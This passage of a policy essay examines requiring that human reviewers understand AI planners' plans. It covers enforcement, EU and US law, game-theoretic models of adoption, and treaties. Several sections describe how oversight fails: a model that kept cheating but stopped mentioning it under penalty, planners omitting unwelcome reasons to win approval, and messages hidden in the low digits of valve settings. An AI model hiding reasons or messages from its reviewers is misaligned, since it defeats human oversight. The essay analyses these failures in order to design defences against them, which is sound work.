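An AI planner, like Nyerere's officials, could also reason well from incomplete records. Suppose the vaccine planner uses a register of public buildings to choose where to vaccinate schoolchildren. It picks one hall whose road floods most Novembers and, in another district, a hall that parents won't use because the police also use it. A school nurse who knows this can correct both mistakes without understanding the planner's model of influenza.

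Better data would prevent some of these mistakes. Just after the Second World War, a British company and the colonial government planned to clear 3 million acres of what is now Tanzania to grow groundnuts. They allowed nine weeks to survey the land and did much of the survey from the air. By 1950 they had cleared less than a tenth of the area and grown fewer nuts than they had sown. They had overlooked irregular rainfall and clay soil that set hard in the dry season. A modern AI with satellite images and soil samples would probably have noticed both. It could also interview every farmer, which Nyerere's planning teams had no time to do. But people may hide things from officials, and they can't always describe what they know or predict how they will react to a new plan. Collecting more information about them also creates records that a later government could misuse.

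People with local knowledge should help review plans, though they can be wrong or have selfish reasons to object. Scott notes that guilds and other groups often keep practical knowledge to themselves. *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024), a study of colonial Mexico, explains that rulers who lack information often let local elites govern for them, and so lose revenue and control. A local leader might oppose a good water plan because it would end a profitable business selling water from tankers. A local nurse may not know whether vaccinating children would protect their grandparents.

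Serious plans therefore need both specialists and local people. Specialists should take a test of their understanding, like the one described earlier. Local people should look for false assumptions about the place and ways the plan could fail there, and they shouldn't have to pass the specialists' test before anyone listens to them.

Local people also need the power to stop or change a plan. Officials in Tanzania held village meetings, but almost always used them to announce decisions and give instructions. In the Ruvuma area, villagers started their own communal farms in 1960, and Nyerere once praised one of these villages as a model. When the government ordered every family to grow an acre of tobacco, the villagers objected that it was a lot of work for no profit. In 1968 the government banned their association and seized its property.

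Scott advises planners to take small steps, prefer changes they can undo, prepare for surprises, and assume that the people involved will later find improvements. The last suggests that an approved plan shouldn't fix every detail. If the vaccine plan lets nurses move a clinic when a road floods, the planner doesn't need to know about every road in advance.

Some plans need more local review than others. Soviet collective farms did reasonably well with wheat, which is hardy and needs little care between planting and harvest. They did badly with fruit and vegetables, and households grew most of these on small private plots. Raspberries, for example, need yearly pruning and careful hand-picking, and they spoil within days.

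The hourly valve schedule is more like wheat, because water behaves much the same in every pipe and sensors can record the pressure. The half-empty reservoir is more like raspberries, because a keeper who has watched it for twenty years may have seen low water stir up silt near the intake in a dry spring. The keeper couldn't judge the planner's simulation, but could ask whether anyone had measured the silt when the water was that low.

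## Can the requirement be enforced?

A city could adopt the comprehension requirement, file a signed approval for every plan, and still carry out plans that nobody understood. To catch this, an inspector would have to confirm that the reviewers understood each plan, that the document they read gave the planner's real reasons, and that the contractors and control systems did what the document described.

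### Did the reviewers understand the plan?

A reviewer's signature shows that they approved a plan, but not that they understood it. Inspectors can learn more from the tests described earlier, in which reviewers predict how a plan would turn out under changed conditions, but they have to give the tests before the results are known. Once a drought has emptied the reservoir, any engineer can explain why keeping it half empty was a mistake, so inspectors can't tell who understood the risk beforehand.

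It is easier to prove that a reviewer did not understand a plan than to prove that they did. If the log shows that an engineer approved the 400-page water plan 40 minutes after opening it, the engineer spent an average of at most six seconds on each page, and the inspector doesn't need to test their understanding. A log that shows 40 hours proves much less, because the engineer may have left the file open while doing other work.

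The result of a test also depends on who sets it. A department that wants its plan approved and the planner's developer both have a reason to write easy questions, so the examiners should work for neither.

### Does the document give the real reasons?

Inspectors can check many of the facts in a plan. To check the claim that a half-empty reservoir leaves room for spring floods, they can compare the empty space with the size of past floods. They can also rerun the planner assuming there will be no floods, as suggested earlier for the vaccine plan.

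Engineers who check a planner's written explanation cannot show that it contains every reason that mattered. If developers trained the planner in a simulator that refilled the reservoir every April whatever the weather, the planner would have learned that low water does no harm. Its explanation that it kept the water low to prevent floods would be true but incomplete, and engineers who checked it would find nothing wrong.

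Approval can make such omissions more common if developers use it as a reward. Suppose the planner sometimes mentions that low water may stir up silt near the intake, and engineers approve 60% of the plans that mention it and 85% of those that don't. Training makes approved behavior more likely, so the planner gradually stops mentioning silt, even without any intention to deceive. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* makes a similar point about models' outputs in general, which are under pressure to look helpful and harmless.

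Developers could keep approvals out of training, but that would not remove the pressure, because customers also select. A city that compares vendors will probably keep the one whose plans its engineers approve most often. A vendor could also have the planner write 30 explanations of each plan and submit the most convincing. If each explanation of a bad plan has a 5% chance of persuading the engineers, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them would is

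1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

An inspector could require one explanation per plan and record every resubmission. But to check that the vendor had not discarded any drafts, the inspector would need access to the vendor's computers, which a rival state would be unlikely to give a foreign inspector.

Rejections also give the planner information. Engineers have to say what is wrong with a plan to get a better one, and the planner can respond by changing the plan or only its wording. The city could check for changes in wording alone by having a second team review a random sample of approved plans and keeping its verdicts from the developer. If the second team rejects far more of them than chance would explain, the planner has probably adapted to the first team. This check works only if the two teams miss different problems.

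### A rule on plans or a rule on reasoning?

The missing reason might appear in the planner's chain of thought, and monitors given access to it have caught much more cheating than monitors given only actions and outputs. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes several changes that make models harder to oversee, one of which is that they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

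Some visible reasoning should remain. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* explains that in a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, a long enough series of steps that depend on one another has to pass through the written text. The information is then in the text, but people may not be able to decode it. And if better models can do more reasoning before they have to write anything down, fewer problems will require written reasoning.

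A rule on reasoning would become harder to enforce as planners improved, because a better planner may need to write less. An inspector who found two pages of reasoning behind a four-hundred-page plan could not tell whether the planner had concealed something or had not needed to write more. A minimum length would not help, since developers could train the model to write extra text just to satisfy a reader. Penalizing alarming content can do harm. When OpenAI penalized a model this way, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

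A developer that intends not to train on a model's reasoning can still do so by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a case in which OpenAI accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their chains of thought. OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects, and the reviewer thought the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised. An inspector would need the company's training records to find such a mistake independently.

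A rule on plans is less exposed to these changes. Even if a planner writes little while it works, it has to write the plan down before anyone else can review it, and engineers can compare the document with the pipes and the rainfall records. But as visible reasoning declines, they lose evidence that the stated reasons are the real ones. Developers can slow that loss by accepting the monitorability tax. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI, because accountability depends on it.

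Reviewers should be required to understand the plan itself, and should use the system's chain of thought mainly to look for reasons to be suspicious. If the chain of thought contradicts the system's explanation of the plan, they should reject the plan until someone resolves the conflict. Agreement between the two is only weak evidence that the explanation is complete.

### Was the approved plan the one carried out?

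The executor is whatever carries out the plan, such as the agents that set the city's valves. Drexler's open agency already separates the executor from the planner. Enforcement becomes much easier if the executor also receives only the approved text.

When the reviewers approve a file, software computes a short digital fingerprint of it, which in practice changes if anyone alters a single character. The executor runs a file only if its fingerprint matches the approved one. The executor has no other connection to the planner, so the planner cannot send it private instructions or replace the file after approval. Inspectors can check these arrangements today with ordinary security tools.

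This also exposes hidden steps. Suppose the reservoir rule works only if somebody opens a bypass pipe in May, but the document doesn't mention the pipe. An executor that has only the document will leave the pipe closed. To make the plan work, the planner has to include the bypass in the document, where an engineer can ask what it is for.

The arrangement is weaker when the text is vague. An executor told to "adjust the valves as measurements come in" has to make hundreds of decisions that nobody has reviewed. If the same model is both planner and executor, it may also pick up information in the text that people miss. In the loan experiment described earlier, summaries conveyed an applicant's nationality without mentioning it. The city could use a different model as executor. It could also have someone reword the plan before passing it on, which would destroy many codes that depend on exact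 wording.

However, rewording can't remove a message hidden in numbers. An hourly schedule for 300 valves over 24 hours contains 7,200 settings. If the last digit of each setting makes no difference to the water, those digits could carry a message of 3,600 letters, at two digits per letter, which is more than a page of text. Rounding the settings before execution would remove the message with almost no effect on the schedule's performance.

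Once a plan has been carried out, inspectors can compare it with the executor's log. This is simple for a command such as "set valve 17 to 40% at 3 a.m.", provided that independent sensors confirm the log. It is much harder for an instruction such as "keep the pressure adequate". AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers now typically use one AI model to watch another's actions and reasoning. However, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

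Some plans will also not cover everything that happens while they are carried out. If a water main bursts unexpectedly at three in the morning, an executor that departs from the plan breaks the rule, but a street may flood while it waits for approval. Reviewers should therefore approve a few emergency actions in advance, such as closing the nearest valves, and require the executor to ask before departing from the plan in any other way.

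### A thousand plans a day

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 plans a day and a reviewer needs 30 minutes for each. That takes 500 reviewer-hours, and at eight hours a day

500 / 8 = 62.5

so the agency needs about 63 full-time people who do nothing else. A large agency could afford this, but half an hour may be only enough to read a plan. Writing the 20-question test described earlier took 40 hours of specialists' time, and the questions worked for only one plan.

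| Work | Hours a day | Full-time people |
|---|---|---|
| Review every plan for 30 minutes | 500 | 63 |
| Write a full test for every plan | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| Write a full test for a random 5% | 2,000 | 250 |
| Question reviewers for 45 minutes about a random 5% | 37.5 | 5 |
| Review the 50 most serious plans for 10 hours each | 500 | 63 |

Sampling is a good way to check on reviewers. Each of the 63 reviewers handles about 16 plans a day, so an examiner who picks 5% of the plans at random will question each reviewer about four times a week. Reading a plan takes the examiner half an hour, and hearing the reviewer explain it takes another 15 minutes. A reviewer who approves plans without reading them will soon be asked about one they can't explain.

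Reviewing a random 5% sample of plans is a poor way to find a rare dangerous one. If one of a day's 1,000 plans would cause a disaster, the sample misses it 95% of the time. An agency that reviewed only the sample and let the rest go ahead would be applying the comprehension requirement to just 50 of the 1,000 plans.

Exempting low-stakes plans gives reviewers more time for the serious ones. If 950 of the 1,000 plans can do little harm, the same 63 people have ten hours for each of the other 50. But someone has to decide which plans are exempt, and a planner that gains from quick approval would have an incentive to label its plans harmless. People could sort all 1,000 in about 33 hours of work, but that allows only two minutes per plan, enough to see what a plan controls but not what it might lead to. If they wrongly exempted 2% of the serious plans, one serious plan a day would go ahead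 without review.

Exemptions are safer when they are based on what the executor can physically do. With the mechanical stops suggested earlier, a plan that can only move the valves is low-stakes, whatever its text contains.

Reviewers can also save time by approving a policy once instead of every plan that applies it. If engineers understood how the planner sets the valves, they could approve the method, set limits, and have software check that each hourly schedule stays within them. Nobody understands that method, so this doesn't help with the valve schedule, but it could help with an agency's thousand daily plans, many of which are probably variations on a few that people understand.

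### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirements for human oversight. They apply to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, including safety components in the water supply and many systems used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it.

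Neither article applies yet. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that an amending law published in July 2026 moved the start date for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. For AI in certain products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amending law also clarifies a grace period for some systems already on the market, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

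Article 86 gives anyone significantly affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Legislators postponed part of the Act, but not this article, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only decisions made with certain high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the right may have little practical effect before then. It also excludes critical infrastructure, so residents could not use it to ask about the reservoir.

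Article 14 comes closest to requiring that people understand a system's recommendations, but it only requires developers to make understanding possible. Nobody has to show that an overseer understood a particular recommendation before acting on it. Article 86 requires disclosure after the decision. A city could comply with both articles and still follow a recommendation that none of its staff could explain.

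European legislators have recently moved further away from testing what people know. The Act originally required organisations to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that staff who work with AI had sufficient "AI literacy". According to the Future of Privacy Forum, organisations now only have to support its development, and the amended text specifies that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. A comprehension requirement with a pass mark would require them to guarantee that individuals reached a set level of understanding, for each plan instead of for AI in general.

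### What American lenders have to explain

US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since long before any lender used machine learning to make the decision. Lenders must notify applicants of a decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders must disclose any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant cannot see its relevance, and the comment gives the age of the applicant's car as one example.

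The interpretation also describes a way to find the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and reports the largest shortfalls. Suppose those who only just passed averaged 30 points for income, 25 for length of residence and 20 for the age of their car, and the applicant scored 28, 10 and 18. The shortfalls are 2, 15 and 2, so the lender reports length of residence.

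To comply, a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", and may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. Nobody at the bank has to know whether people who move often repay less reliably, or why they might. The law requires the stated reasons to be true, which many explanations of AI plans can't guarantee, but nobody has to understand them.

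For three years the CFPB's guidance came closer to a comprehension requirement. In a 2022 circular, the agency told lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. That would have kept some opaque models out of use however well they predicted repayment. CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew the circular and 66 other guidance documents in May 2025. The agency said it wanted to issue guidance only where doing so reduced the burden of compliance, and that it was cutting its enforcement back to what statutes require.

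The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from a statute and a regulation, not the circular. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists the three main changes to that regulation that took effect in July 2026. They concern discrimination, the discouragement of applicants, and special lending programmes.

Little is known about whether lenders comply. A notice that cites length of residence looks the same whether or not that was the real reason, and the applicant has no way to check. A regulator could take a sample of refusals, improve only the factors the lender cited in each, and rerun the lender's model to count how often the decision changed, but nobody appears to have published such a count.

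## Would rival developers and states adopt the requirement?

A developer that follows the comprehension requirement gives up its planner's best opaque plans, while a rival that ignores it can still use its own. Whether developers would accept this depends on how much performance they would lose, how much business rivals would take, and how much of the danger from opaque plans they would face themselves.

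### A choice between two developers

Suppose two AI developers each earn 100 a year if neither adopts the requirement and nothing goes wrong. Adopting it reduces a developer's performance by 10%, which lowers its earnings by 10, and a rival that hasn't adopted it takes another 10 of its business. But each developer that uses opaque plans adds to the risk of a disaster that would hurt both, at an expected cost of 12 to each. These numbers are invented. In each cell, developer A's result comes first.

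| | B adopts | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 90, 90 | 68, 98 |
| **A does not** | 98, 68 | 76, 76 |

If B adopts the requirement, A earns 98 by ignoring it and 90 by adopting it. If B ignores it, A earns 76 by ignoring it too and 68 by adopting it alone. A does better by ignoring the requirement whatever B does, and the same is true of B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both ignore it and earn 76, although each would earn 90 if both adopted it.

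More generally, let *T* be the direct cost of adopting the requirement, *kT* the business that moves to a rival without it, and *d* the danger that each unrestricted developer creates for each of the two. A developer that drops the requirement gains (1 + *k*)*T* and suffers *d*, so it keeps the requirement without any agreement if

*d* > (1 + *k*)*T*

Both developers are better off if both adopt the requirement, provided that 2*d* > *T*. With *T* at 10 and *k* at 1, they face a prisoner's dilemma if the danger, *d*, is between 5 and 20. The next table shows one developer's earnings under different assumptions.

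| Cost and danger | Both adopt | Only the rival adopts | Only this developer adopts | Neither adopts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 10, danger 12 | 90 | 98 | 68 | 76 | Neither adopts |
| Cost 4, danger 12 | 96 | 92 | 80 | 76 | Both adopt |
| Cost 10, danger 25 | 90 | 85 | 55 | 50 | Both adopt |
| Cost 10, danger 4 | 90 | 106 | 76 | 92 | Neither adopts, and both prefer this |
| Cost 10, danger 25 from one unrestricted developer and 30 from two | 90 | 85 | 55 | 70 | Depends on trust |

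The last row may best describe a catastrophe, because one careless developer could do most of the damage. In that case, each developer wants to adopt the requirement only if the other does. With these numbers, a developer should adopt it only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will, so evidence about the rival's behaviour could determine the outcome.

Developers in the first row can also keep to the requirement if they expect to compete for years. Each can adopt it and threaten to drop it if the other cheats. A developer that cheats gains 8 a year until its rival finds out. Both then fall back to 76, and the cheat loses 14 a year. Over ten years, a cheat caught after two years gains 16 and then loses 112. The threat fails if the rival can't detect the cheating, or if two years are enough to win the market for good.

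Some organisations have no rivals. A city's water company won't lose its customers to the next city, so in this example it would bear only the direct cost of 10 to avoid a danger of 12, and it should adopt the requirement even if no one else does. A trading firm or an army that adopted it alone could lose far more to an opponent.

### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), models a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI and one team wins outright. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between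 teams. When *μ* is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But the team also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of races it would have won anyway. It stops cutting safety when these effects balance:

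*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the team takes full precautions. The table shows the probability of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when *μ* is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

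The race is usually more dangerous when more teams compete, and it is safer when they are less hostile to each other. More surprisingly, it is also more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leading team takes risks if it knows another is close behind.

There are exceptions. Extra teams can lower the risk if skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, because a weak team that takes big risks is then less likely to win. With *μ* at 10 and enmity at 1, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

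These results don't count against inspections, because the harmful information in the model is about who is ahead, not who takes precautions. Inspectors could confirm that a developer's reviewers understand its plans without publishing how good the planner is. The model also leaves out agreements, which Armstrong and colleagues suggest as a way to escape the race. It applies to the comprehension requirement only where plans affect who wins. A developer whose staff had to understand every idea its AI proposed for training the next model might well fall behind, but the same rule for water plans would hardly slow it down.

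### What developers have promised

In July 2025, researchers at rival companies published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint appeal to preserve readable reasoning. They included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, endorsed it. The researchers all wrote as individuals, so the appeal did not bind their employers.

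They asked developers to create standard tests of how well people or monitors can use a model's chain of thought, and to publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. They also asked developers to consider the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, if a model's reasoning became less informative during training, a developer might release an earlier version. A developer that released a model with a new design and no readable reasoning might explain that choice in the system card.

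The appeal also warned about firm commitments. The authors thought that training a model's reasoning directly might make the model much safer, and that a promise never to interfere with the chain of thought could rule this out. They would accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a dramatic improvement in alignment. Even researchers who wanted to keep reasoning readable were therefore reluctant to ask for a binding rule.

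OpenAI has since acted on the first two requests. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released most of the company's test data and the code for its scores, and added results to the system cards of several existing models. They hoped other developers would report results too. OpenAI promised to include the scores in future system cards for as long as this kind of monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy, so it can end the promise by changing that strategy. Outsiders cannot see whether the scores affected any decision about training or release, which was the third request.

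No other leading developer appears to have made a binding commitment to keep its models' reasoning readable. None, including OpenAI, appears to have promised to carry out only plans its staff understand.

### Reasons to adopt the requirement alone

In the first example, a developer gains 8 a year by ignoring the requirement. If adopting it brought an added benefit worth more than 8 a year, the developer would do better to adopt it, even if the rival did nothing.

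Liability could give developers a reason to adopt the requirement if courts made them pay for the damage that opaque plans cause. But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth 500 gains 8 a year from using opaque plans, which have a 1% chance each year of causing 10,000 of damage. The expected damage is 100 a year, but the developer can lose only 500, so its expected liability is at most 5 a year, less than it gains. Liability therefore works better for a failed vaccine schedule than for a national disaster, where the requirement matters most.

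Insurers could charge less if a developer's plans came with independent tests of the reviewers' understanding. But insurers usually set prices from past claims, and they have almost none for disasters that nobody could foresee because nobody understood the plan. An insurer might refuse to cover such losses, though a customer who couldn't get cover might then insist on plans that people understand.

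Customer demand is most likely to encourage adoption in public services. A city's engineers have to defend its water plan to residents and the council, so they may pay more for an AI planner whose reasons they can check. A hedge fund mostly wants profitable trades and may prefer a strategy that nobody else can follow.

Competition discourages developers from adopting the requirement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that on 29 September, the day leading AI companies signed a safety accord at the White House, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent, capable and independent. OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In a leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic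 or existential risks to humanity". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would delay its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". But investors who pay such prices expect fast growth, and a company that rejected its planner's best ideas would have to explain to them why its rivals were growing faster.

### What governments have proposed

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of controls:

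- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

In December the companies agreed on dates for putting this into practice. By 31 December 2026, each has to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each has to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for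 finishing their work.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "a start", and the text leaves room for later laws. None of the accord's four layers requires anyone to understand an AI's plan. A company could include comprehension tests in its minimum standards, and the auditor could then check them, but the company could meet every deadline without including them.

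The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree on a broader principle, that people must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*). Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Depending on how negotiators define human oversight, it could include a duty to understand plans, or it could require only that an official can switch a system off, which is a kind of control even if the official doesn't know what the system is doing.

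MIRI's draft treaty between the United States and China, which has fifteen articles, is much more specific (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025; MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations. By 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times that number. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Owners of more than 16 advanced chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them to monitored buildings. Either country could ask for an inspection at short notice, and would have to give a year's warning before leaving the treaty.

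The MIRI treaty is meant to stop anyone from building a strongly superhuman planner, so it gives up far more capability than the comprehension requirement would. It would allow narrow AI for uses such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation. It does not require people to understand plans, so a city could follow a narrow system's advice without understanding it.

*AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends, but does not predict, a less restrictive arrangement called Plan A. The United States and China would track AI chips, inspect each other's data centres, and raise a shared limit on AI capability together. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, leading companies would also have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. This would reduce the incentive to race, since a company could not keep a discovery to itself.

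Plan A comes closest to protecting readable reasoning. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says developers under the deal would no longer need to rush towards unreadable chains of thought, so people could monitor the reasoning carefully. This monitoring is meant to help people control the AI systems, but the deal would not require people to understand every plan. Alexander describes the hope that trustworthy AI advisers could convince voters and politicians that a policy will work, which means people would often be relying on trust. In the scenario, people give AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons around 2040, once they are very sure the systems are aligned.

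### What could a rival check?

A rival that has promised to follow the requirement will want evidence that the other side is following it too. It could start with published tests, such as OpenAI's, which anyone can run on a model whose reasoning they can read. But it would need a competitor's chains of thought to confirm that competitor's scores, and even confirmed scores would not show that reviewers had understood a plan.

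Rivals also need to know the rules that others are following. The US government has kept its voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish it. Critics quoted in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A company can't tell whether its competitor has passed a strict test or an easy one if neither the test nor the result is public.

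Auditors could see more than rivals can. They could question reviewers about a random sample of approved plans and report only whether the reviewers passed. Suppose a developer carries out 1,000 plans a year, 10 of which nobody understands, and auditors examine 5% of them. The auditors would have about a 40% chance each year of finding at least one of the 10 (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so the cheating would go undetected for about two and a half years on average. In the ten-year example above, that is too short for cheating to be worthwhile. But the developer might keep its opaque plans out of the records the auditors see, and under the accord it would also choose and pay the auditors.

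The two sides could make records harder to falsify by exchanging digital fingerprints of their plans before they act. A fingerprint doesn't reveal what a plan contains, but an inspector could later use it to check whether a side had replaced the original plan with a clearer version. The exchange would not reveal a plan whose fingerprint a side never shared.

Hardware checks work well for limits on training, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous breakthrough with the remaining 1.5%. These checks are much less useful for the comprehension requirement. A data centre uses the same electricity whether or not anyone understands the plans it produces, and a country can run a planner with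 far fewer chips than it needs to train one. If a country owned 10 million chips, the hidden 1.5% would be 150,000, which is probably enough to produce many secret plans.

The two sides would also disagree about what counts as a violation. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan doesn't say what the countries should do between noticing something unsafe and destroying each other's data centres. MIRI's draft gives a country five days to answer a complaint and lets the treaty's council arbitrate. Even so, it would be much harder to settle whether a foreign engineer understood a reservoir plan than whether a building contained too many chips.

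### How double hulls spread

Costly safety rules have sometimes spread without a treaty at first, because companies had to follow them to reach customers. In 1990, a year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled oil in Alaska, the US Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required new tankers to have double hulls to trade at American ports. Owners of older ships had until as late as 2015 to replace or convert them. A second hull makes a ship more expensive to build and leaves less room for oil, but few owners wanted to lose access to such a large market.

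An owner who ordered a double-hulled tanker for American customers could use it anywhere. In 1992, members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, agreed to require double hulls or an equivalent design for new tankers worldwide. Every owner ordering a new tanker then faced similar costs. European countries pushed to phase out single hulls faster after the tanker *Erika* broke up off France in 1999.

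A large buyer of AI plans could try the same approach. If the European Union, or a group of big cities, bought plans only from developers whose explanations let independent reviewers pass a test, developers everywhere would have a reason to improve their explanations. The buyers could test their own reviewers, so they wouldn't need to trust the developer or inspect its computers. A developer that learned to explain water plans well to European engineers could sell the same planner in Asia at little extra cost.

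The comparison has two weaknesses. An inspector can count a ship's hulls by looking, whereas a test of understanding takes many hours and can go wrong. More importantly, every tanker has to enter a port, but many AI plans never reach a customer. A developer's plan for training its next model and a general's plan both stay inside the organization, so buyers have no chance to refuse them.

### When joint adoption is plausible

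Rivals are most likely to adopt the requirement together if it covers only a few plans with very high stakes. Both sides would then keep most of the benefit of their planners, and inspectors would have fewer plans to check. Adoption would also be more likely if good explanations had reduced what each side loses by complying, as translators did for school maths, and if a serious accident had convinced both sides that an opaque plan could hurt them as well as their rival. Agreement is easier with two or three developers than with twenty. In public services, large buyers could begin requiring understandable plans without any agreement between states.

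Conditions like these have produced agreements before. MIRI points out that governments often seem to lack the political will for a policy until a crisis creates it. It suggests small first steps, such as a joint promise by the United States and China not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. A mutual promise that people must understand any AI plan involving nuclear weapons might be a similar first step, because both countries would suffer from a mistake and neither would give up much business.

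The case against joint adoption is stronger for AI research and most military planning, where an advantage over a rival is worth the most, plans are secret, and inspectors would have to see what each side most wants to hide. The most valuable plans may also be ones humans can't understand, so each side would give up the most by complying when it was most tempted to cheat. Arms agreements also don't last forever. Alexander notes that the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026.

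The leader also has more to lose than the follower. Suppose the best plan people can understand is worth 100, the leading country's planner can produce a plan worth 130, and its rival's can produce one worth 110. If both adopt the requirement, the leader gives up 30 and the rival only 10, and the leader's advantage of 20 disappears. Plan A predicts a similar split over its own proposal. It says China would have good reasons to accept a deal because China is behind, and it predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies. The leader would have a reason to agree only if it expected to lose its advantage anyway, or thought its own opaque plans were too dangerous to use.
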